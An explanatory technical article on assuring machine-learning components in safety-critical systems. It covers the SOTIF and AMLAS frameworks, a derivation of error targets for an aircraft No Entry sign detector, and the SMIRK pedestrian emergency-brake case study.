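# Design-time measures for reducing insufficiencies in machine-learning components of safety-critical systems

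## How a trained model becomes unsafe and what can be changed before deployment

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the brakes of an aircraft, the emergency braking of a car, or the software that recommends drug doses in intensive care. Engineers increasingly build parts of such systems with machine learning (ML). To recognise pedestrians, for example, they collect labelled images and run a training algorithm that fits a model to them, instead of writing the rules themselves. An ML component consists of the trained model, the pre-processing that prepares its inputs, and the post-processing that checks its outputs.

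Before deployment, the developers of an ML component need an assurance argument, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. If the evidence does not support that claim, the developers can change the design and test again. These changes are design-time measures, while operation-time measures detect or compensate for wrong outputs as the system runs.

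### Danger without a fault

Car makers manage faults under ISO 26262, a series of functional safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Functional safety concerns the hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. A malfunction may result from a random hardware failure or from a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the software. This approach is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, and that engineers therefore need only guard against malfunctions.

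A trained model can be unsafe even when its code has no bugs and the processor has no defects. It may output "no pedestrian" for an image that contains one because its fitted parameters produce that result. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that the usual software checks, such as those for pointer errors or division by zero, still make sense for the platforms that train and run the model. But these checks are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in the model itself.

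The companion standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually abbreviated SOTIF. It concerns the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance when it omits how the car should treat an uncommon road sign, or in the technical capability of a part, such as the limited range of a sensor. The standard's introduction singles out functions that use machine learning as a case where these causes matter. In one example from ISO (2022), no part is broken, but an automatic emergency brake on a motorway mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The brake's inaccurate perception is a performance insufficiency, and the circumstance that brings on the mistake is the triggering condition.

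ISO accepts that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but it covers the two in separate standards because the remedies differ. A team can fix a coding fault by correcting the code, but an insufficiency may require it to collect other data, train a different model or narrow the conditions of use. Even then, the team will seldom know that the insufficiency is completely gone. The standard on insufficiencies covers design, testing and operation, but excludes cyberattacks and long-established functions such as airbags. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

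The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several ways in which vision systems can make errors even when every part is working. The training data may not cover all the conditions the system will meet. Training methods tend to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A model may also rely on a spurious correlation. For example, one model meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. People who label the images also make mistakes, such as leaving out a box around an object or giving it the wrong name.

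Distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the system receives in use, can also make a model unsafe. It can occur even when the kinds of input stay the same. If cases that were rare in training become common after deployment, the error rate rises although the model has not changed. This happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is moved to a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The National Academies conclude that ML perception systems will never be perfect and that system designers have to plan for this.

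### One pedestrian detector, from cause to failure

Simon Burton, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, arranges such weaknesses in a causal chain adapted from classical dependability theory. In that theory, a fault produces an erroneous state, which produces a failure. Burton replaces the fault with an insufficiency of the model.

Suppose a car has a front camera and a neural network that draws a box around every pedestrian it finds. The developers trained the network on many thousands of street images, nearly all of which show people upright and in full view. Few show a person half hidden behind a parked vehicle, and even fewer show this at dusk. This gap in the training data is the *cause*. It may stem from a missing requirement, because the specification said "pedestrian" without stating how much of a person has to be visible.

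The trained network's poor generalisation to half-hidden figures in low light is the *insufficiency*. It is present on every journey but has no effect on most of them. If a child steps out between two vans at dusk, that scene is the *triggering condition*, and the network's output for that frame, which has no box around the child, is the *error*.

An error does not always cause harm. Post-processing may compare the boxes with radar data or carry a box forward when it disappears for a frame or two. If the radar comparison shows an obstacle and the car brakes, the error causes no harm. But the network may never have drawn a box around this child, leaving none to carry forward, and the child's radar echo may be lost among the echoes from the vans. A *failure* occurs only if no later step catches the error and the misses continue until the car can no longer stop in time, because the component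 has then violated its safety requirement.

If a defective memory chip had erased the bounding box, the driver would have noticed no difference, but ISO 26262 would cover the fault and replacing the chip would fix it. Here the miss came from the trained model, so the same images would produce it in every car of the series.

Design-time measures act on the causes of an insufficiency to reduce or prevent it, while operation-time measures aim to stop an error from leading to a failure. Burton also warns of exacerbating factors that weaken both kinds of measure. Developers may not find enough images of a rare scene to fill the gap in the data, and they may have difficulty tracing a missed detection to its cause if nobody can explain the network's calculations.

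### The safety contract and the measured failure rate

To decide whether the detector is good enough, the developers first have to say what it must do. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose. A usable requirement states which figures count as pedestrians, from what distance and at what degree of concealment the component must find them, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it takes an unsafe action. Burton writes such requirements as a safety contract with two parts, a set of assumptions A about the inputs and their surroundings and a set of guarantees G about the outputs:

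∀ i ∈ I : A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of possible inputs, and M(i) is the output of the whole component, including post-processing, for input i. The output must meet the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions, but the contract sets no requirements for other inputs. If the assumptions A include "the camera lens is clean", a missed detection through a muddy lens does not breach the contract, though the argument must then include separate proof that something keeps the lens clean.

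Besides correct and missed detections, the guarantees can cover how far a bounding box may deviate from the true position or how errors cluster. They may also require that slight changes such as sensor noise don't alter the output, or that confidence match accuracy, so that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In his pedestrian example, Burton asks that the component detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. N and the range depend on the car.

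Nobody can check the contract for every possible street scene. A weaker condition takes its place, namely that the probability of meeting G, given that A holds, reaches an acceptance criterion, AC. An acceptance criterion is in general the level of safety at which people will tolerate the remaining risk; in Burton's formula it is a minimum probability. That true probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is designed to operate, and for something as complex as city traffic those frequencies are never fully known. So the developers count instead. The measured failure rate is

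λ = (in-scope inputs whose output violates G) ÷ (all in-scope inputs)

and the component passes if

1 − λ > AC.

Suppose the developers collect 10,000 test inputs that satisfy A, and the outputs violate G on 12 of them. Then λ = 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0012 and 1 − λ = 0.9988, so the component narrowly fails an acceptance criterion (AC) of 0.999. Ten violations would give exactly 0.999, which also fails because 1 − λ must be greater than AC, so the component passes only with nine or fewer.

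The count gives every input equal weight, although some street scenes are more common than others. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 inputs come from daylight, with 2 violations, and 100 come from darkness, with 10 violations. The failure rate is then about 0.0002 by day and 0.1 by night. If the car does a fifth of its driving in darkness, the expected failure rate on the road is 0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.1, or roughly 0.02, which is about seventeen times the measured λ. This is why Burton says that test inputs should reflect the distribution expected in the target ODD.

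Even with a representative sample, λ may not reflect whether misses occur in succession. If G applies frame by frame, twelve misses spread over twelve pedestrians give the same λ as twelve successive misses of one child. Post-processing can bridge isolated misses fairly easily, but a long run of misses can lead to a collision. A rate estimated from a sample is also statistically uncertain, and a lower target rate requires a more precise estimate.

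Averaging causes problems in training as well as in testing. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average loss over the training set, so a model can reach a low overall error rate while performing poorly in rare conditions. For this reason, the National Academies find that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards, and they call for components that maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. This requirement is stricter than meeting 1 − λ > AC on one pooled test set, and closer to meeting it separately in each scenario.

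### Four categories of evidence

Because a single rate can mislead, Burton rests the argument on four categories of evidence, and he expects none of them to suffice alone.

Developers measure the component's failure rate on a sample and compare it with a validation target, a measurable value that serves as evidence that the acceptance criterion is met. The sample has to represent the operating domain and include edge cases that are likely to reveal failures. These aims conflict, because a test set full of hard cases no longer represents ordinary traffic.

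The second category covers analyses of the insufficiencies behind that figure. One can analyse how errors are distributed across the input space and separate false negatives (missed pedestrians) from false positives (reported pedestrians who are not there). Burton regards false negatives as harder to detect in post-processing and potentially more dangerous, so it may be worth accepting some scattered false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Standard benchmark scores are of limited use for this choice. Other analyses search systematically for triggering conditions or measure how much an image can be disturbed before the output becomes wrong. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, can point to the reason for a miss, but inspecting them mainly adds confidence to other findings.

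The third category is operation-time measures, which include confidence estimates for each output, checks on whether an input resembles the training data, checks on whether a pedestrian's measured speed is plausible, and a second calculation from other sensors. The system around the component can also help, for instance by slowing the car in bad weather. The evidence for such a measure is its diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that it catches.

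In the running example, higher post-processing coverage can make up for a weaker network. Suppose the network made 60 errors and post-processing caught 48 of them, a coverage of 80%, leaving the 12 violations. To get down to nine, the developers can raise the coverage to 85% without changing the network, or keep the same coverage and improve the network until it makes 45 errors. Improving the network is a design-time measure, and it is the only option for a class of errors that has no effective check at run time. Burton notes that false negatives may be such a class.

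Design-time measures are the fourth category, used when the first three do not make a convincing case. They fit the list awkwardly because a design change is not itself evidence. Developers have to show its effect by measuring the failure rate and analysing the insufficiencies again, and they may then need to adjust the operation-time measures too. Burton describes this process as a cycle that developers repeat until the risk is acceptable, judged partly on numbers and partly on a qualitative assessment of how effective the measures are.

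He writes the combined argument as an implication. For each property k of the model, the developers show that a measured value E reaches its validation target VT and that the run-time coverage OT reaches its required level DC:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

The arrow stands for an inductive inference, which is weaker than a logical one. The component may still be too dangerous even if all the conditions on the left hold, because the listed properties were the wrong ones or the tests did not measure them well. Burton speaks of a "leap of faith" that good evidence makes as small as possible, but he gives no method for measuring how large it still is.

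### Matching a measure to a cause

Burton sorts design-time measures into four groups.

- *Redefining the operating and system context:* the developers restrict where or when the component operates, or add redundancy around it, and revise its safety requirements to match.
- *Selecting the ML technique:* they choose a learning approach that is inherently able to represent the function in question, and justify the choice.
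- *Setting criteria for the training data:* they refine the rules by which they select training examples, often after an analysis of triggering conditions has exposed a gap.
- *Optimising the architecture and the model:* they tune hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers), change the structure of the model, or extend the mechanisms that deal with its remaining errors.

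Only the first group can leave the trained model unchanged. If the developers of the imaginary detector limit it to daylight, 9,900 in-scope inputs and 2 violations remain, and 1 − λ rises to 0.9998, above 0.999. The network is no better at finding people in the dark, so the car now has to recognise reliably when it is dark. The National Academies point out that a detector for the limits of the operating domain will make its own errors if it relies on an ML component.

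Choosing among the groups requires an analysis of why the errors occur. Burton suggests starting from possible insufficiencies and working out what they could lead to, in the style of failure modes and effects analysis, a long-established engineering method. He also suggests working deductively from a failure found in testing back to its cause. His table for a pedestrian detector sets out the results, and two of its rows concern the same kind of error.

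| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Metric | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification; scalable oversight | Balanced training set | Coverage of the ODD model | Not applicable |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated softmax values | Temperature scaling | Remaining error rate; remaining accuracy rate | Not applicable |

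In the first row, the model gives wrong classes because it has not learned enough about some part of its domain. The causes are an incomplete specification and the problem of scalable oversight, which here means that people cannot check the right answer for every situation the model may meet. The remedy is a more balanced training set. To measure progress, the developers model the operating domain along dimensions such as light, weather and concealment, and determine how much of it the data cover.

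The second row addresses a different cause, unreliable confidence values. A classifier uses a function called softmax to turn its raw scores into values between 0 and 1, which other parts of the car may treat as probabilities. These values are often unreliable. For example, a network may assign 0.95 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one constant, which the developers choose using data kept out of training, so that the network's confidence better matches its accuracy. The metrics then measure how often the component is confident and wrong, and how often it is confident and right.

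The two remedies address different problems, so swapping them would achieve little. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive constant, which never changes which class scores highest, so it cannot correct a wrong classification. It only lets the rest of the system treat a doubtful answer as doubtful. More balanced data may improve the classifications but leave the confidence values as misleading as before. Someone who knew only that the component misclassifies pedestrians could not tell which remedy to try. Neither row lists an operation-time measure, so both problems have to be addressed during design.

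Some of the metrics also do not measure the model's errors directly. Coverage of the ODD model, for example, is a property of the data, so full coverage does not show that the model makes fewer errors. Only retesting the model can show that. For false positives caused by a shift in the data, Burton's table marks design-time measures "not applicable" and relies instead on detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time. Burton presents the table as an excerpt from an example analysis. It contains no test results, so it shows how to reason from cause to measure but does not establish that any of the measures works.

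### AMLAS: from evidence to a safety case

Burton's framework gives the conditions that evidence should meet but little guidance on how a project team should produce and record it. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, fills much of that gap. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form. The method has six stages: defining the scope, deriving ML safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template of claims and supporting evidence that the team fills in for its own component. Together, the completed patterns make up the component's safety case, the document that sets out the assurance argument. The stages form a loop, as in Burton's cycle,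 so if verification uncovers conditions under which the model violates a requirement, the team may go back to revise the requirements and gather more data. Engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace, and it has informed guidance in several sectors, including work on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence of its applicability so far, most of it for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and they leave open how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements. AMLAS also needs a system-level process, such as the one in ISO 21448, to supply the hazards and the tolerable level of risk. For setting that level, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) points developers to comparison with an existing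 system, established safety standards, and the judgement of experts and users who know the setting.

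## An aircraft braking example: how good the model has to be

Judging whether evidence is sufficient requires a stated target, and AMLAS leaves project teams to choose the metrics and values. In civil aviation, such values can come from safety assessments, which produce quantitative safety objectives. Each objective is an upper limit on the average probability of an event with adverse effects. Until now, engineers have applied these limits only to hardware. For software, the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process where an error would have worse consequences. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives numerical targets for a neural network from a safety objective, using an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft as the example. The aviation industry has no settled method for deriving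 such targets. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still drafting their guidelines for machine learning in August 2025 and planned to publish them in June 2026.

### The warning system and its two hazards

The system is adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead of the aircraft, and pre-processing turns the video into a sequence of images. A deep neural network classifies each image by whether it shows a No Entry sign, which marks an area closed to aircraft. Post-processing confirms the sign if enough of twelve successive results are detections, in any order. A controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

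The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to recognise a sign from up to 85 metres away. At top speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign.

If the alert fails to sound, a distracted crew may enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road that crosses the airfield. If it sounds when there is no sign, they may brake unnecessarily. The original case study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this to a malfunction, like a false alert, because the network can miss a sign while every part of the system is available and working.

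The safety assessment rates both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor, meaning that either could slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. This rating depends on the pilots, who look out for signs themselves and so remain the main safeguard, with the alert as extra protection.

### From the safety objective to a single sign

A minor failure condition is allowed to occur with an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ per flight for an average flight of four hours. Engineers divide this allowance using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to make the whole system fail. The tree for the alert includes malfunctions of the cockpit warning system, the controller, other hardware and the ML component. The ML component's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a figure Pai keeps from the earlier case study.

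The next step depends on exposure. The assessment assumes that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight. If the component misses each sign with a small probability q, the chance of missing at least one of the two is close to 2q, so the allowance for one sign is half of 4 × 10⁻⁴. This gives the first requirement:

Pr(T = 0) < 2 × 10⁻⁴

T = 0 means a sign is present but the component does not confirm it. The component must confirm at least 99.98% of signs, missing at most one in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign.

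### From a single sign to a single image

A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so it may seem odd to assign it a failure probability. The randomness comes from the images that the aircraft happens to meet. Pai adds up the probabilities of all the inputs x for which the network's output f(x) differs from the correct answer y:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Burton's measured failure rate λ is a sample estimate of the same kind of quantity.

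The model of the component is then very simple. Each of the n = 12 images is a trial with two outcomes, a hit or a miss, and the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p. If the trials are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. With y now standing for the smallest number of misses that prevents confirmation, the chance of missing the sign is

Pr(T = 0) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = y to n,

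where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n.

Pai chooses a rule that confirms a sign after at least six hits in twelve images, so seven misses prevent confirmation. The chance of missing the sign then reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. The network's target is p ≤ 0.1, which leaves a margin. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. Voting over twelve images therefore allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000.

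The two remaining targets concern data. A network's generalisation error is its expected error over its whole input domain, including inputs it has never seen. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, this error equals the failure probability defined above, so it must not exceed 0.124. Developers can only estimate it on a test set, where the network may miss at most 10% of the signs, meaning its recall must be at least 0.9.

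A different voting rule would change the target even if the network stayed the same. Pai reads the limits on p off a graph as roughly 0.087 for a rule that requires seven hits and 0.177 for one that requires five. Solving the formula gives slightly tighter limits of about 0.083 and 0.17. The original case study by Dmitriev and colleagues required five hits and allowed p up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution, which only approximates the binomial. With five hits and a p of 0.19, the binomial formula yields 4 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign, twice the limit.

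Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for each group of twelve images, which is the mean number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. It is unclear how developers should apply this ratio. If it were a limit on every group, it would permit two misses but not three. A network that misses exactly 10% of images independently will have three or more misses in about 11% of groups, so the limit would reject a network that meets all the other targets.

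The derivation's main advantage is that it gives a reason for each number. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, earlier work from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, requires a runway-sign network to have an average precision above 95% in normal lighting and clear visibility. A safety engineer cannot work out from that figure alone how many signs an aircraft will miss.

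### How the assumptions move the target

The number of signs per flight is the easiest assumption to vary. The table gives solutions of the binomial formula for different numbers of signs, with the component's allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and the six-hit rule unchanged. The row for two signs is the case Pai works out.

| No Entry signs per flight | Permitted chance of missing one sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
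|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.138 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.087 |

Doubling the exposure halves the permitted chance of missing a sign but lowers the limit per image by only about a tenth. The chosen target of 0.1 still meets the objective at seven signs per flight but narrowly violates it at eight. An airline that uses airports with many more signs would need a better network or a different voting rule.

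The target changes so little because a missed sign requires seven misses among twelve images, and seven independent misses are very unlikely. If the images were completely dependent, so that the network detected the sign in all twelve or in none, voting would not help. A network with p = 0.1 would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. To meet the limit, it would need a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, and every doubling of the exposure would halve that rate.

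Real images lie between these extremes. Twelve pictures taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so whatever hides the sign in one is likely to hide it in the next. Even a little of this clustering matters. Suppose low sun spoils one approach in a hundred, and the network misses the sign in 60% of images on those approaches and 9.5% on all others. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. But on the spoiled approaches it fails to confirm the sign about two times in three, and these cases alone bring the chance of missing a sign to 0.0067, 33 times the limit.

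Pai accepts that successive outputs are not independent but defends assuming independence as a way to write requirements. Developers must still verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences and may not use the binomial model to show that it complies. The defence holds for the requirements as a whole because they include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. The per-image targets would not be enough on their own, since the network in the low-sun example meets both the 0.1 limit and the recall target but is far too unreliable for the aircraft.

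The third assumption is that p stays constant, which requires that the inputs in service stay within the operating domain and show no distribution shift. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, illustrates how much a change of conditions can affect a network's error. It examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, using networks that other researchers had trained on simulator images. A network trained on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images. Another network, trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images, still had an error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions.

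Those errors are in position and heading, so they cannot be converted into a rate of missed signs. But the binomial formula shows that even a much smaller decline would put the braking system over its limit. If the miss rate per image rises from 0.1 by day to 0.2 at night, the chance of missing a sign at night is 3.9 × 10⁻³, about twenty times the limit. Even if the aircraft meets only one sign in ten at night, the average over all signs is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, still more than twice the limit.

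### Whether realistic data can confirm the targets

To find out how much test data the network needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average measured on a sample lies far from the true average. For a tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ of exceeding it, the number of independent samples must be at least

η ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε has to fit within the gap between the test target of 0.1 and the highest acceptable rate of 0.124. Pai takes half of this gap, ε = 0.012, and sets δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. If the network misses exactly 10% of the signs in such a test, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it is conservative. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would reduce the number of samples to about 6,800.

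Exposure affects the number of test samples needed much more than it affects the target. With four signs per flight, the highest acceptable rate falls to 0.111, and the gap between it and 0.1 shrinks to less than half its previous size. If the developers keep the test target at 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 121,000 samples instead of 26,393. They could avoid most of this increase by training a better network and lowering the test target too.

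A simulator can produce tens of thousands of images. Paul and colleagues report 26,396 test images for the runway-alignment network, almost exactly the number in the braking example. But the simulated camera took one frame per second on a single runway, and neighbouring frames from one run are not independent samples. Twelve images from one approach are not independent samples for the sign detector either, so a cautious team would use one image per approach. It would then need 26,393 approaches, or about 13,200 flights with two signs each.

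At that scale, the team might as well test the limit for each sign directly, on whole approaches. About 34,500 independent approaches with no missed signs would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99.9% confidence. This test requires no assumption about how misses cluster within an approach, but the approaches must still represent the airports, weather and light of normal service.

Published data for runway signs fall well short of this. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on images from two flight simulators, and one reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. Their data requirements cover three American airports in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, but only from dawn to dusk. A table that traces images to these requirements lists 552 images, about 2% of the number that the braking example needs. The camera is between 10 and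 16 metres from the sign, but an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs 20 metres to stop even if it brakes at once, so a perfect score on these images does not show whether the network can recognise a sign early enough. The targets per image are within reach of a large test programme, but Pai does not train or test a network against them and leaves validation of the method to future work.

### Robustness and false alerts

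The derivation also leaves out robustness, the ability to give the right answer when an input is slightly disturbed. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) found that an image classifier under development at Airbus was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Pai proposes dividing the permitted generalisation error of 0.124 into one part for failures of robustness and another for ordinary unseen images. If disturbed images account for more than 0.024 of this error, a miss rate of 0.1 on ordinary images is too high.

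False alerts are a larger gap. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and derives no target for false detections. Pai concedes that the present requirements are therefore too optimistic, and suggests using a model with more than two outcomes per image.

False alerts also have more opportunities to occur than missed signs. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, but a false alert can occur whenever it taxis with no sign in view. If each group of twelve images takes 1.2 seconds, a ten-minute taxi contains about 500 groups. If false alerts had the same allowance as missed signs, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, the probability of a false alert in each group could be only 8 × 10⁻⁷. Under the six-hit rule and the same assumption of independence, the network could then wrongly report a sign in about 3% of images. If five hits were enough, the figure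 would fall to 1.6%. The five-hit rule therefore allows the network to miss signs in more images but requires it to wrongly report them in fewer, a trade-off that does not appear in a derivation based only on missed signs.

A second network can reduce false alerts. In Dmitriev and colleagues' system, a monitor compares the outputs of two networks with different designs and training data, and suppresses the output unless both report the same sign in roughly the same place. A false alert requires both networks to make the same mistake. But the monitor also suppresses correct detections when the second network misses the sign or places it elsewhere. Dmitriev and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. In a braking system that is allowed to miss only 0.02% of signs, the suppressed detections would have to count as misses too.

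## A pedestrian emergency brake: restricting the operating context

The targets for the aircraft brake hold only while its inputs stay within the operating domain. When a component misses a target under certain conditions, its developers can exclude those conditions from the domain instead of changing the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians with a very small domain. A Swedish group of companies and researchers built it to run in a driving simulator. They chose near-ideal conditions so that they could complete a whole safety case for its ML component, following AMLAS, and even then the case needed 34 pieces of documentation. They also published the code, the images and the test results, so outsiders can trace what the restriction achieved and what it left unsolved.

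### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists the driver on country roads and controls only the brakes. A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software works out how soon the car would hit each one if both kept their present speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. The detector, a small neural network of a widely used type called YOLO, draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.

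If there is a box, a filter checks whether its contents resemble the training images. The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so if the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. A last check applies simple physical rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. If the object passes all the checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

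The filter is meant to prevent ghost braking, an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than ghost braking, but one that the driver can still avert by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

### The operating domain and the simulated data

The ODD is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, running through open green fields. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead, and the sensors are clean. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements cover only upright people, so SMIRK need not brake for someone sitting or lying on the road.

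All the images come from the simulator. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying the speed, direction of movement and distance from the car. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes. They also included some images of an empty road or a cylinder in the training data.

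They held back a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final test. They used the remaining figures and shapes for an internal test during development. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final test on 208,884 images.

### Test results, overall and by subgroup

SMIRK has six numerical performance requirements, and it met two of them easily. In the final test, the largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. In the driving tests, the detector took at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100. The table gives the final test results for the other four requirements. The rates per image include the few images without a pedestrian.

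| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

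On its own, the detector produced twice as many false positives on the new figures and shapes as the limit allows. Its developers had set its confidence threshold to meet this limit on the development images. About half of the false positives came from pyramids and half from the child. A detection of the child can count as a false positive because a box is correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would still be right in such a case.

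The filter removed every false detection of a shape but also rejected real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the filter meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the requirement on successive images. Their wording allows two or more misses in no more than 1% of five-image sequences, whereas their results table gives the limit as 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. So neither version of the component, with or without the filter, meets all the limits as written.

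The filter's mistakes also fell very unevenly on the three figures in the final test.

| Pedestrian images, all distances | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Any figure at the edge of the image | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

The construction worker is the only man in the final test, so the results that Borg and colleagues list under male pedestrians are his alone. In the internal test, where the only man wore business casual clothes, the filter added just ten misses. The worker's clothing, which none of the training figures wore, is therefore a more likely cause of his results than his sex.

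According to the published counts, all 2,762 detections that the filter removed were of pedestrians within 50 m of the car, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. The three figures followed the same scripts, so each should account for about a third of the pedestrian images at that range, or some 29,000. On this estimate, SMIRK with the filter missed the worker in about 9% of them. The limit for all pedestrians together is 7%, and the overall result of 3.2% does not show that the rate for the worker is above it.

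SMIRK also ignores an object in all later images once the filter has rejected it, so a single mistaken rejection can prevent the system from braking for a real person.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 m ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian was 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

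A test passed if SMIRK started to brake, so neither collision counts as a failure. The model made no error in these two drives. The ODD allows pedestrians to appear too close for the car to stop, and a better detector would not change that. In 13 further drives towards a shape, SMIRK never braked.

### Why excluding conditions lowers the failure rate

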